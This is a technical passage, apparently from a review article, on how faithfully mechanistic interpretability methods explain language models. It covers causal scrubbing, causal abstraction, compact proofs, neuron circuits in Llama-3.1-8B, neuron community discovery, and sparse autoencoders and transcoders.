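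"A wave with frequency 12 and a starting angle of 40 degrees" could exactly describe one of these neurons. Someone could read 512 such descriptions without suspecting that the layer adds numbers. The descriptions made sense once Yip and colleagues saw that the neurons together approximate an area. The approximation was off by only 3 to 5 percent.

The same network contains a real version of the h₁ − h₂ problem. For most neurons, a single frequency explained more than 96 percent of the variance in the neuron's input, but the formula that follows from these main frequencies explained only 86 percent of the variance in the model's output scores. A slightly different formula explained 98 percent. The difference came from a much weaker second frequency in each neuron. On some inputs, the main frequencies score the right answer only slightly above the others, and the weaker frequencies compensate.

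### Scrubbing away everything the explanation calls irrelevant

Since scores for the parts aren't enough, researchers have looked for ways to test a whole explanation at once. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 method from Redwood Research, treats an explanation as a set of predictions about which activations one can swap without hurting the model's performance.

Suppose a model receives three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B does the same for the second, part D reports whether either check succeeded, and part C is irrelevant. The test works roughly as follows:

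1. Pick an input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Work backward from the output. For each part with a job, randomly pick another input on which that job has the same result. For A, (8, 0, 4) will do, because 8 is also above 3.
3. Use the part's activation from the new input, after making the same kind of swap in the parts that feed into it.
4. For irrelevant parts such as C, use the activation from any random input.
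5. Repeat this for many inputs and compare the model's performance with the original.

Redwood Research first tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. In their explanation, two attention heads check whether the string has as many opening as closing parentheses and whether it starts with an opening one, and a third head checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. Scrubbing with a detailed account of the first two heads preserved 88 percent of the model's performance, and scrubbing with a detailed account of the third preserved 84 percent. Using both accounts together preserved 72 percent.

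The two shortfalls, 12 and 16 points, account for all 28 points lost in the combined test, so in this case the errors simply added up. If they kept adding up at this rate, an average of 14 points per piece, an explanation with seven pieces would preserve almost nothing, and explaining a language model would take far more than seven.

The second test concerned induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. In the standard explanation, which many people had considered well established, one attention head records which token came before each position, and another uses this to find what followed A last time. This explanation preserved only 35 percent of the performance. After the researchers added several pathways, such as comparing three consecutive tokens instead of one, the expanded version preserved 86 percent.

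A high score does not guarantee that an explanation is complete. For example, a model might follow a rule of thumb and have other parts that suppress it where it doesn't apply. On text where the rule does apply, the suppressing parts only interfere, so an explanation that omits them can look better than it is. The method also can't distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data.

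Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later admitted he was confused about what the percentages mean. He also wrote that the poor scores helped persuade the group to give up interpretability research, and doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of any model other than a toy one.

### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction asks whether a network carries out a particular simple algorithm. It uses the interchange interventions described earlier, but applies each swap to both the network and the algorithm:

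1. Write an algorithm with named intermediate values.
2. Match each value to a part of the network.
3. Choose a base input and a source input. In the algorithm, replace a value with the one from the source, and do the same to the matching part of the network.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree. The share of swaps on which they do is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are 1:

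h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂
output = true if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

The network is right on all four possible inputs, but not because h₁ carries the first input and h₂ the second. We can test this by taking (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and copying the first value from the source into the base. The algorithm then has two ones, so it outputs "true." In the network, the same swap changes h₁ to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94. Their sum is only 1.54, so the network outputs "false."

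Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees recovers the two inputs exactly, and every swap then agrees with the algorithm. This gives little reason to reject neurons as units of explanation, because these two have no nonlinearity and so no special status. But it does show that correct behavior is weak evidence about how a network works. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), a similar network that was also right on all four inputs disagreed with the algorithm on 6 of 32 swaps, an accuracy of 81.25 percent.

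Geiger and colleagues used gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, to search for the best directions in two trained networks, and reached 100 percent in both. One network received four items and judged whether the first pair and the last pair were either both matching or both mismatched. The other was a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, as when "dog" becomes "mammal." The language model seemed to compute whether the first word implies the second, but a closer look showed that this value split into two, one for each word. The description was therefore open to doubt despite its perfect score, because the model might only have been storing the words at that point.

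*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Alpaca had to say whether a price was between two limits, which it did correctly 85 percent of the time. The paper compared Alpaca with four algorithms that solve the task perfectly. The two that check the price against one or both limits agreed with Alpaca on at least 85 percent of swaps. The other two, which use the midpoint between the limits or treat the limits as a single interval, agreed on only about 72 percent, not far above the 60 percent that random directions gave. So the test can separate explanations that predict the same answers. But it covered only one or two values in one narrow task and left the rest of Alpaca unexplained.

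Searching for directions carries its own risk. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a complicated enough map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they reached 100 percent on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. A perfect score then reflects the map more than the network. Explaining a model by its own neurons largely avoids this problem, because the axes are fixed in advance and the researcher can choose only which neurons to match with which values.

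### How short can a faithful account be?

The surest way to pass all these tests is to describe everything in the model. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, although not a useful one. The same is true of the full list of a model's weights. A description is useful only if it is shorter than the model, and shortening it usually makes it less accurate.

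Rewriting a network exactly doesn't solve this. Chu and colleagues showed how to turn any network built from ReLUs or similar functions into an equivalent set of linear formulas, one for each pattern of neurons that are on or off. For the XOR network, with t = x₁ + x₂, there are three:

| Neurons on | When | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | t ≤ 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 0 < t ≤ 1 | t |
| A and B | t > 1 | 2 − t |

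This is short and exact for every input, including the odd case of 3 and 0, where it gives −1. But each additional neuron can double the number of patterns, so a network with 100 neurons could have up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

Gross and colleagues measure both qualities together by turning an explanation into a computer-assisted proof that the model's accuracy is at least some number. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation needed to check it. Proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes no work and no understanding. Running the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs gives the exact accuracy, but it requires no understanding either. An explanation helps by letting the proof skip cases. For anything the explanation leaves out, the proof has to assume the worst case.

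| Proof | Computation steps | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the head's two halves separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use what each half does | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but combine the parts crudely | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows concern composition. Suppose two parts contribute to the right answer's score. When the largest number is even, the first part contributes −10 and the second contributes 0. When it is odd, the first contributes 0 and the second −10. Each part's worst case is −10, so a crude proof uses a total of −20. But the two worst cases never coincide, so the real total is always −10. Gross and colleagues used a trick to track this kind of dependence, which doubled the accuracy they could guarantee.

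They had no such trick when they simplified several of the model's weight matrices one at a time. Each simplification caused only a small error, but they couldn't rule out that the errors would reinforce one another. The proof therefore had to allow for a total error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so it guaranteed nothing. They suspect there is often no short reason why such errors stay small. If so, an account of a large model built from descriptions of its parts might be accurate in practice without anyone being able to show that it must be.

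Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 small networks to work out the result of applying two rearrangements of five objects one after the other. Earlier researchers had published two accounts of such networks, and both correctly described individual neurons in every network that Wu and colleagues examined. But neither included a precise description of how the neurons combine to produce the answer, and a proof based on one of them could not guarantee an accuracy above 0 percent.

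A fuller account, which also covers how the neurons work together, gave an average guarantee of 50.4 percent in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. The guarantee was close to 100 percent for about half of the networks and zero for the others. In many of the failures, the researchers then found specific ways the network departed from their account.

A guarantee of zero doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, since a better proof might give a stronger guarantee from the same explanation. But intervening on the networks, the usual alternative to proof, did worse here. Earlier researchers had used interventions to support one of the accounts. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which that account could not be true, and the results again supported it.

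Proven limits on error are still much higher than measured errors. In the network that adds by approximating an area, the real error was 3 to 5 percent, but Yip and colleagues could only prove that it was below 48 to 70 percent, depending on the frequency. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead presents algorithms that find circuits in image networks and certify that the circuits agree with the full network across a whole continuous region of inputs. No one has yet produced a proof of this kind for a full language model, where trying every input is impossible and the errors of many layers could combine.

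### Replacing a whole layer with descriptions

The most direct way to test whether descriptions add up to the model is to replace many units at once with predictions from their descriptions. No one seems to have published an attempt to do this for all the original neurons in even one layer of a language model. The closest attempt is *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), which used learned features instead of neurons. Paulo and Belrose first trained a transcoder to imitate the MLP block in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The transcoder had 32,768 features, of which only 32 were active on any token.

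A language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, then used the description and the text to estimate how active each feature should be on the last token. Paulo and Belrose replaced the real activations with these estimates and measured how well Pythia predicted the next token. They needed 327 million estimates to cover 10,000 pieces of text.

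With all the features replaced, the model did about as well as it would have with the layer's output set to zero. Its loss was similar to that of a version of Pythia trained on only 10 to 15 percent of the data. The transcoder caused some of this damage, and the descriptions caused the rest. Using the transcoder with its real activations had already raised the loss to about that of a version trained on 25 percent of the data.

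The main problem was false alarms. The simulator was right about only 80 percent of the inactive features, so it wrongly activated roughly 6,500 features per token. Even at 99 percent, it would have wrongly activated about 330, ten times the number that should be active. Paulo and Belrose corrected for this by rescaling the estimates so that each feature was active about as often as it should be, but this also switched off many features that the simulator had rightly activated. A description that would look good in a test of a single feature was far too imprecise when combined with the errors from 32,767 others.

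The result may not carry over to neurons. A layer of Pythia-160M has about a tenth as many neurons as the transcoder had features, so there would be fewer chances for a false alarm. But far more neurons than features are active on each token, and the simulator would have to predict each one's strength correctly. The descriptions and the simulator would also be better today. Goodfire's 2026 simulations worked fairly well for one neuron at a time, on passages where it fired strongly, but nobody has reported what happens when such simulations replace a whole layer of neurons.

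## How much behavior can small groups of neurons explain?

Researchers can run an easier test than replacing a whole layer with descriptions. They leave a small group of neurons running normally, remove all the others, and check whether the model still does some task. This shows how many neurons a person would have to describe to account for the behavior, but not whether anyone can describe them correctly, because the remaining neurons keep their real activations.

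### Scoring a circuit

Arora and colleagues ran this test on subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The secretaries near the cars," the model should prefer "have" to "has." They measured the preference as the difference between the scores the model gives the two verbs before it turns scores into probabilities. To remove a neuron, they set it to its average activation. They then compared the average preference, m, in four versions of the model:

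- m(all), the original model
- m(none), with every neuron removed
- m(circuit), with only the circuit's neurons left
- m(rest), with only the circuit's neurons removed

Two measures follow from these:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))
completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it does the task as well as the full model. It has a completeness of 0, because the model can't do the task without the circuit. Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better.

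Faithfulness and completeness are both needed because a model may have a backup. Suppose two groups of neurons can each give the right verb a lead of 4, and later layers limit the total lead to 4. A circuit with only one of the groups has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, because the other group still produces the full lead when the circuit is removed.

The measures also compare averages, which can hide errors. If a circuit doubles the model's preference on half the sentences and eliminates it on the other half, its faithfulness is still 1.

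### Choosing the neurons with RelP

Testing neurons one at a time would take a separate run for each of Llama's 458,752 neurons. A common shortcut is to estimate each neuron's effect from the derivative of m with respect to its activation, which measures how much m changes when the activation changes slightly. One backward pass through the model gives the derivatives for all neurons, and multiplying each derivative by the change in that neuron's activation gives the estimate.

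The estimate can be very poor, because a derivative describes only tiny changes and a deep network is far from linear. Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared such estimates with the results of real swaps. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006. With their own method, relevance patching or RelP, it was 0.956. Arora and colleagues developed the same method at about the same time. For subject–verb agreement, it works as follows:

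1. Run the model on a sentence and on a counterpart with the other number, such as "The secretary near the cars," and record every neuron's activation.
2. Treat some of the model's nonlinear parts as constants, fixed at their values on the first sentence. These are the attention weights, the number that rescales the residual stream before each block, and the factor 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) in the Swish function.
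3. Work backward through this simplified model to find the derivative of m for each neuron, halving the result at every point where a gated neuron multiplies its two sums.
4. Multiply each derivative by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two sentences.
5. Rank the neurons by the result and keep the top ones.

The halving prevents double counting. The gated neuron from earlier had a gate sum of 3, another sum of 4 and an activation of 11.4. Multiplying each sum by its derivative gives 11.4 both times, for a total of 22.8, twice the neuron's activation. With the halving, each sum contributes 5.7. Without the halving, the error would double again at every further MLP block on the path.

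The simplified model serves only to choose the neurons. Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

### Two hundred neurons for agreement

Earlier studies had found that circuits made of neurons were far too large to be useful. Arora and colleagues argue that this was partly because those studies wrongly counted the coordinates of the MLP block's output vector as neurons. Circuits made of activations from before the block's second matrix multiplication (the down-projection) were about 100 times smaller for similar scores.

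Suppose, for example, that only one neuron matters for a task. Its activation is 2 and its output vector is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), so it adds (1, −1, 1, −1) to the stream. A circuit made of activations needs one unit, but a circuit made of output coordinates needs all four. In Llama, an output vector has 4,096 coordinates. Arora and colleagues suggest that activations work better because the nonlinearity makes the neuron axes special but not the output coordinates. They also found that the highest-scoring activations were spread through the model's layers, while the highest-scoring output coordinates were mostly in the last two.

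With RelP, about 200 neurons, or about 0.04 percent of the model's total, were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on subject-verb agreement. That is no more than a circuit of learned features needed. But the test was narrow. The sentences came from four templates, the attention heads ran normally, and the score compares only a singular verb with a plural one, so the circuit doesn't have to explain why the model expects a verb at all. The connections are also much harder to reduce than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues had to keep roughly 100,000 connections to reach 80 percent faithfulness.

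Many of the inspected neurons had sensible roles. One in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages, and one in layer 29 fires before forms of "be." The automatic descriptions were less helpful. For example, the Transluce catalog describes the layer-17 neuron's positive pole as responding to "words indicating qualities or categories."

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied a two-step task. To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorized a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

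Their method found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the answer. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital," "state," "Dallas," "Texas," "say a capital" and "say Austin." Researchers at Anthropic had used learned features to find the same six groups in a different model.

Arora and colleagues tested the groups with a form of steering, multiplying the activations in one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state, as expected if the model works out the state first. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fit their labels, but steering the "state" group did not change it.

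The negative pole of neuron 8,079 in layer 23 belongs to the "say a capital" group. On most of 50 similar questions, changing this neuron alone could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

These results show that some neurons do what their descriptions suggest. They are weaker evidence about the whole circuit, because the researchers chose 23 of 257 neurons for their clear descriptions and then chose how strongly to steer each group. They also left out 12 neurons that were active in every circuit they traced. A later system, *ADAG*, groups the neurons in a circuit automatically, so a person doesn't have to choose the interesting ones.

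Choosing neurons by their descriptions can also miss important ones. When Arora and colleagues traced addition problems, they found a neuron in layer 21 whose contribution almost perfectly separated sums ending in 1 from all others. The catalog describes this neuron as responding to the word "and" before lists.

### Twenty-eight neurons that add

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) explained a group of addition neurons in much more detail. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Earlier work had shown that language models represent the months as points on a circle, but Llama doesn't find the answer by moving six places around it.

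To test this, the researchers searched for the part of the residual stream that carries the result after layer 18 and copied it between prompts. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February." When they copied it from a month question into an addition problem, the model gave the matching sum more than 60 percent of the time, counting answers that were off by exactly 100, such as 114 instead of 14. The model gave the matching sum even for some month questions it had originally answered wrong. For example, when asked which month is twenty months after October, it had often computed 30 correctly but failed to convert it to a month.

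Feucht and colleagues then looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors point largely into this part of the stream. They found 28, or 0.2 percent of the layer. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent. Setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86 percent. All but one of the neurons that the same procedure picked out for months, weekdays and hours were among the 28.

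The neurons work with several circles at once, and each circle represents a number by its remainder after division. The table extends an example from Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, which presents the same research to a wider audience.

| Numbers per turn | Angle for 6 | Angle for 8 | Angle for the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | The sum is even |
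| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | It is 4 more than a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 144° | It ends in 4 |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | It is about 14 |

The numbers 14 and 15 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the largest circle, so a small error could turn one into the other, but they are on opposite sides of the smallest circle. When the researchers removed just the two neurons that handle odd and even numbers, the model's predictions shifted toward the numbers next to the right answer.

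Each of the 28 neurons belongs to one circle. A neuron for the circle of 10 responds the same way to seven hours after 06:00 and seventeen hours after 16:00, because its activation depends only on the last digits. Each neuron contributes its output vector multiplied by its activation, and the contributions from all the neurons for one circle add up to a vector that points to the right place on that circle.

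This comes close to explaining the behavior with neurons, because it briefly describes each part and gives a rule for combining them. But it covers only one layer, and not completely. With only the 28 neurons active, most of the remaining errors were on problems with two large numbers, so the group probably lacks some neurons for the larger circles. Feucht and colleagues did not study how later layers turn 14 into February. They also had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size to change the model's answer by moving points around them. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

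### Finding groups without choosing a task

Both of these studies started from tasks that people had picked. In November 2026, Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire took the opposite approach in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter on the same text, and only then asked what the groups do:

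1. Run the model on 10 million prompts from educational websites, Wikipedia and mathematical web pages. For each prompt, estimate every neuron's effect on the most likely next token by multiplying its activation by a derivative, and keep the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers.
2. Build a graph by linking two neurons if they appear in the top lists for the same prompts much more often than chance would predict.
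3. Use a community detection algorithm called Leiden to divide the graph into groups of strongly linked neurons. Repeat this at six settings, from coarse to fine, and keep groups of up to 128 neurons.
4. Test the groups on another 10 million prompts.

The comparison with chance in step 2 matters because some neurons appear in the top lists very often. If two neurons each appear for one prompt in 1,000, they should appear together for about 10 of the 10 million prompts by chance. Finding them together 100 times would be strong evidence of a connection. If each appears for one prompt in 10, they should appear together about 100,000 times by chance.

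As a check, the researchers applied their neuron-ranking method to the arithmetic tasks from *Arithmetic in the Wild*. The top 40 neurons in layer 18 included 17 of the 28 addition neurons on ordinary sums and 14 of the 15 that matter for weekdays.

A group must then pass three tests on a prompt. Each test sets certain neurons to zero, only at the prompt's last token, and measures the KL divergence from the original prediction. The zeroed neurons are in some or all of the layers that contain the group's neurons.

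| Test | Neurons set to zero | KL divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Is the group necessary? | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Is the group sufficient? | All except the group and the "always on" neurons | At most 0.2 |
| Are the layers necessary? | All except the "always on" neurons | At least 0.7 |

If the model was originally certain of the next token, a divergence of 0.7 means the token's probability fell to about 50 percent, and 0.2 means it fell to 82 percent. The third test rules out trivial successes, because any group of neurons would seem sufficient if the model could do without those layers entirely.

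The 17 "always on" neurons each rank among the most important for more than a fifth of all prompts. Arora and colleagues excluded some of them from their circuits. Neither study explains what these neurons do, although a full account of the model would have to.

### Six neurons for "an"

One of the groups contains six neurons, in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. It helps the model follow the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel sound. After "Diagnostic services play an," the model's top prediction is "essential." Without the six neurons, the top prediction is "crucial."

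Shilov and colleagues tested the group of six neurons on 8,000 prompts ending in "an," whether or not the group had passed the tests on them. Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. Keeping only those six neurons and four "always on" neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in the six layers, which gave a median of 3.15. Perhaps some of the other neurons favor words like "crucial" that would fit the sentence if not for the "an," and the six neurons normally outweigh them. Some common expressions, such as "to give you an example," did not depend on the six neurons.

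To find out how the six neurons share the work, the researchers tried all 64 combinations of them on 100 prompts, with the layers' other neurons set to zero except for the "always on" ones:

| Neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All but those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All but those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
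| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 can do most of the group's job alone, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing because the other neurons compensate. As in the earlier example of five neurons that support the same answer, removing this group's neurons one at a time would not reveal their role. The replacement test's score for a single neuron would not reveal it either, because removing one neuron does almost no damage for a description to repair.

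Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting." Another group, which copies names from earlier in a text, such as the filename "Delta.exe," doesn't work this way. Removing a single layer 23 neuron from that group raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### One prompt in ten

Across the test prompts, 10.3 percent had at least one group that passed all three tests. The share falls when a single group has to account for more layers or when groups have to be smaller:

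| Layers that one group must explain | Largest group allowed | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 128 neurons | 10.3% |
| At least 4 | 128 neurons | 8.7% |
| At least 12 | 128 neurons | 3.3% |
| At least 1 | 16 neurons | 6.7% |
| At least 8 | 16 neurons | 2.5% |

Some groups would pass by luck, since the researchers tried thousands of groups on many combinations of layers. To measure this, they shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping the groups' sizes the same. In a smaller run with one million prompts, the shuffled groups explained at least one layer for 2.9 percent of prompts, compared with 9.9 percent for the real groups. Shuffled groups may sometimes pass because they contain one crucial neuron, like the one in the copying group.

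The same run showed that activation size is a poor guide to a neuron's importance. When the researchers ranked neurons by activation alone, as Tigges and colleagues did in their sparsity test, the groups covered 2.7 percent of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled groups.

"Explained" has a limited meaning in these figures. For most of the covered prompts, a group accounts for fewer than 12 of the model's 32 layers. The other layers, the attention heads and all earlier token positions run normally. The tests also identify which neurons matter without showing what they compute.

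Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify the groups found at one of the six settings. Some of its labels may be wrong, but they give a rough picture:

| Type of behavior | Share of groups | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Holding down a particular word | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |

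The groups at this setting covered 5.7 percent of all prompts, so retrieval and computation account for less than 0.2 percent of the total. An auditor would usually care more about retrieval and computation than about whether the model can complete the phrase "each other."

### What the unexplained prompts show

Some of the other 90 percent of prompts may also depend on small groups of neurons that the method missed. The relevant behavior may have been too rare in the 10 million prompts, the ranking may have left out some of the neurons, or the algorithm may have put them in different groups. At each setting, a neuron can belong to only one group, even if it takes part in several computations. Because the researchers looked only at the last token of each prompt, they also couldn't find groups that work across several positions, as when some neurons process the numbers in "2+5=" and others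 add them.

Redundancy can also make a prompt fail the tests. If two small groups can each produce the right answer alone, neither counts as necessary, even though both may be easy to understand. Predictions that depend mostly on attention would fail too, because removing neurons would hardly affect them.

The low coverage shows that nobody can yet explain most of Llama's predictions with a list of small neuron groups, even one layer at a time. We don't know how much more a better search would find. The researchers suspect that training gives a behavior its own small group of neurons when the behavior is common and needs an exact answer, as with grammar or closing parentheses. They did not test this, and common behaviors are also easier for their method to find. If they are right, even better searches will find small groups for only some behaviors, because much of what a model does is neither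 common nor exact.

### Does a task have a circuit?

Researchers could also try to cover the model by tracing one task after another. This would work best if each task had a stable set of neurons. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this stability in five models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters. For each of six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions, they traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples. They used two tracing methods, one of which was RelP.

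The neurons were specific to their task. Removing a task's own circuit typically lowered accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. When Li and Subramani built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks instead, the difference was only 1 to 5 points, because circuits for different tasks shared most of their parts.

But the neurons changed from one example to the next. Li and Subramani counted a neuron as part of a task's shared circuit if it appeared in at least half of the examples. Typically, only about 4 percent of the neurons in an example's circuit met this standard. The two methods also produced different shared circuits for the same task. Of all the neurons in either circuit, only 16 percent were in both.

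This result seems to conflict with the finding that 200 neurons were enough for agreement, perhaps partly because the two studies used circuits of very different sizes. Li and Subramani's main results count the top 10 percent of neurons for each example, which is at least 22,900. Four percent of that is more than 900 neurons, and many of the other neurons in the top 10 percent may have had little effect. But Li and Subramani also found low reuse in smaller circuits, so size is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Another difference is that Arora and colleagues used sentences from a few templates, which probably makes the same neurons matter each time.

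A task's circuit falls short of a global account because it describes the neurons that matter on average, and the model may rely on others for a particular input. Explaining all six of Li and Subramani's tasks would also give an auditor little idea which neurons the model would use for a seventh, because the shared circuits of different tasks had almost no neurons in common unless the tasks were closely related. Related tasks can share neurons, as when the addition neurons in layer 18 help with questions about months and weekdays, which also involve addition.

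## Are learned features better parts than neurons?

Researchers can explain a model using units that are easier to describe than its neurons. After 2023, most of the field did this by training a second model to re-express the first one's activations as learned features. Tigges and colleagues object that this means studying a model "through a learned proxy." How much this objection matters depends on how accurately the second model represents the first.

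### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector of activations x, converts it into a much longer list of feature activations f, and tries to rebuild x from the list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each row of W_enc is the direction that makes one feature fire, and the matching column of W_dec is the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Researchers call the full set of features a dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

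L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which leaves most features at zero on any input. λ sets the balance between the two. The columns of W_dec have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns.

The design comes from the superposition hypothesis. If a layer represents many more concepts than it has neurons, but only a few at a time, a long list with few active entries should have room for each concept. For the three concepts stored in a triangle, an autoencoder with one feature per corner would convert the vector for A, (1, 0), into the activations 1, 0, 0 and rebuild it exactly. When A and B are both present, the vector is (1/2, √3/2) and the activations are 1/2, 1/2, 0. The rebuilt vector is (1/4, √3/4), which has the right direction but half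 the length.

The penalty also causes some error. If a feature's activation f should be 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the activation is 0.9. TopK autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations. JumpReLU autoencoders set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.

### Transcoders and replacement models

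A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model but not how the model computed them. A transcoder has the same structure, but it takes the input of an MLP block and learns to predict the block's output:

L = |MLP(x) − ŷ|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

where ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec. It can therefore stand in for the block. Its features work much like ReLU neurons, since each one fires on a single direction in the input and adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the output.

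Researchers build a replacement model by substituting transcoders for all the MLP blocks. For a given prompt, they also fix the attention weights and the numbers that rescale the residual stream at the values they had in the original model. One feature's direct contribution to the input of a later feature at the same token position is then

contribution = a × (d · e)

where a is the earlier feature's activation, d is the vector it adds, and e is the direction that makes the later feature fire. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and d · e is 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the input of a "say Austin" feature. Mapping all these contributions gives an attribution graph, which traces the model's answer from the tokens of the prompt through the features to the output. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced graphs of this kind in 2025.

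Transcoders are never exact, so the graph also includes error nodes. Each one is the difference between what an MLP block added on this prompt and what its transcoder predicted. The error nodes make the final output match the original model's, but they have no descriptions. The graph covers only one prompt and takes the attention weights as given, so it is not a global account of the network.

### How many features, and how clear are they?

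Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* reports "many millions of features" in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 had 16 million features. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders with 262,144 features for a single layer of Gemma 3 27B, about 12 for every neuron in that layer. Transcoders of that size for all 62 layers would have 16 million features in total. A person reading one description a minute would need 271,000 hours to read them all, compared with 22,000 hours for the model's neurons.

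Researchers hope the extra reading will bring clarity. Learned features did far better than neurons in the 2023 ratings by Bricken and colleagues, and later automated ratings also favored them. But Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that the result depends heavily on which activations the raters see. They gave a language model ten excerpts for each of two units and asked which unit a new excerpt belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from the strongest activations, if the researchers treated each pole of a neuron as a separate unit, but noticeably worse when the excerpts came from the whole range of activations.

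Even clear descriptions of features can fail to show which one affects the model's answer. Researchers writing on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, collected ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. For a prompt asking the color of a sapphire, three features all seemed related to blue, judging by the words they promoted. To tell them apart, the researchers had to look more closely at the text that activated them and at their effects on later features.

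### What the dictionary leaves out

In 2024, Bushnaq estimated that replacing the activations in one layer of a model's residual stream with the output of one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time usually made the model as bad as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. To study how features in different layers interact, researchers need several autoencoders at once, which could make the model even worse.

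In a reply to Bushnaq, Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, proposed judging dictionaries by explainability as well as by reconstruction. A feature is explainable in Gao's sense if people can state conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for it to fire. A dictionary can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. For example, a dictionary with more active features can reconstruct the activations more accurately, but it gives a person more to read.

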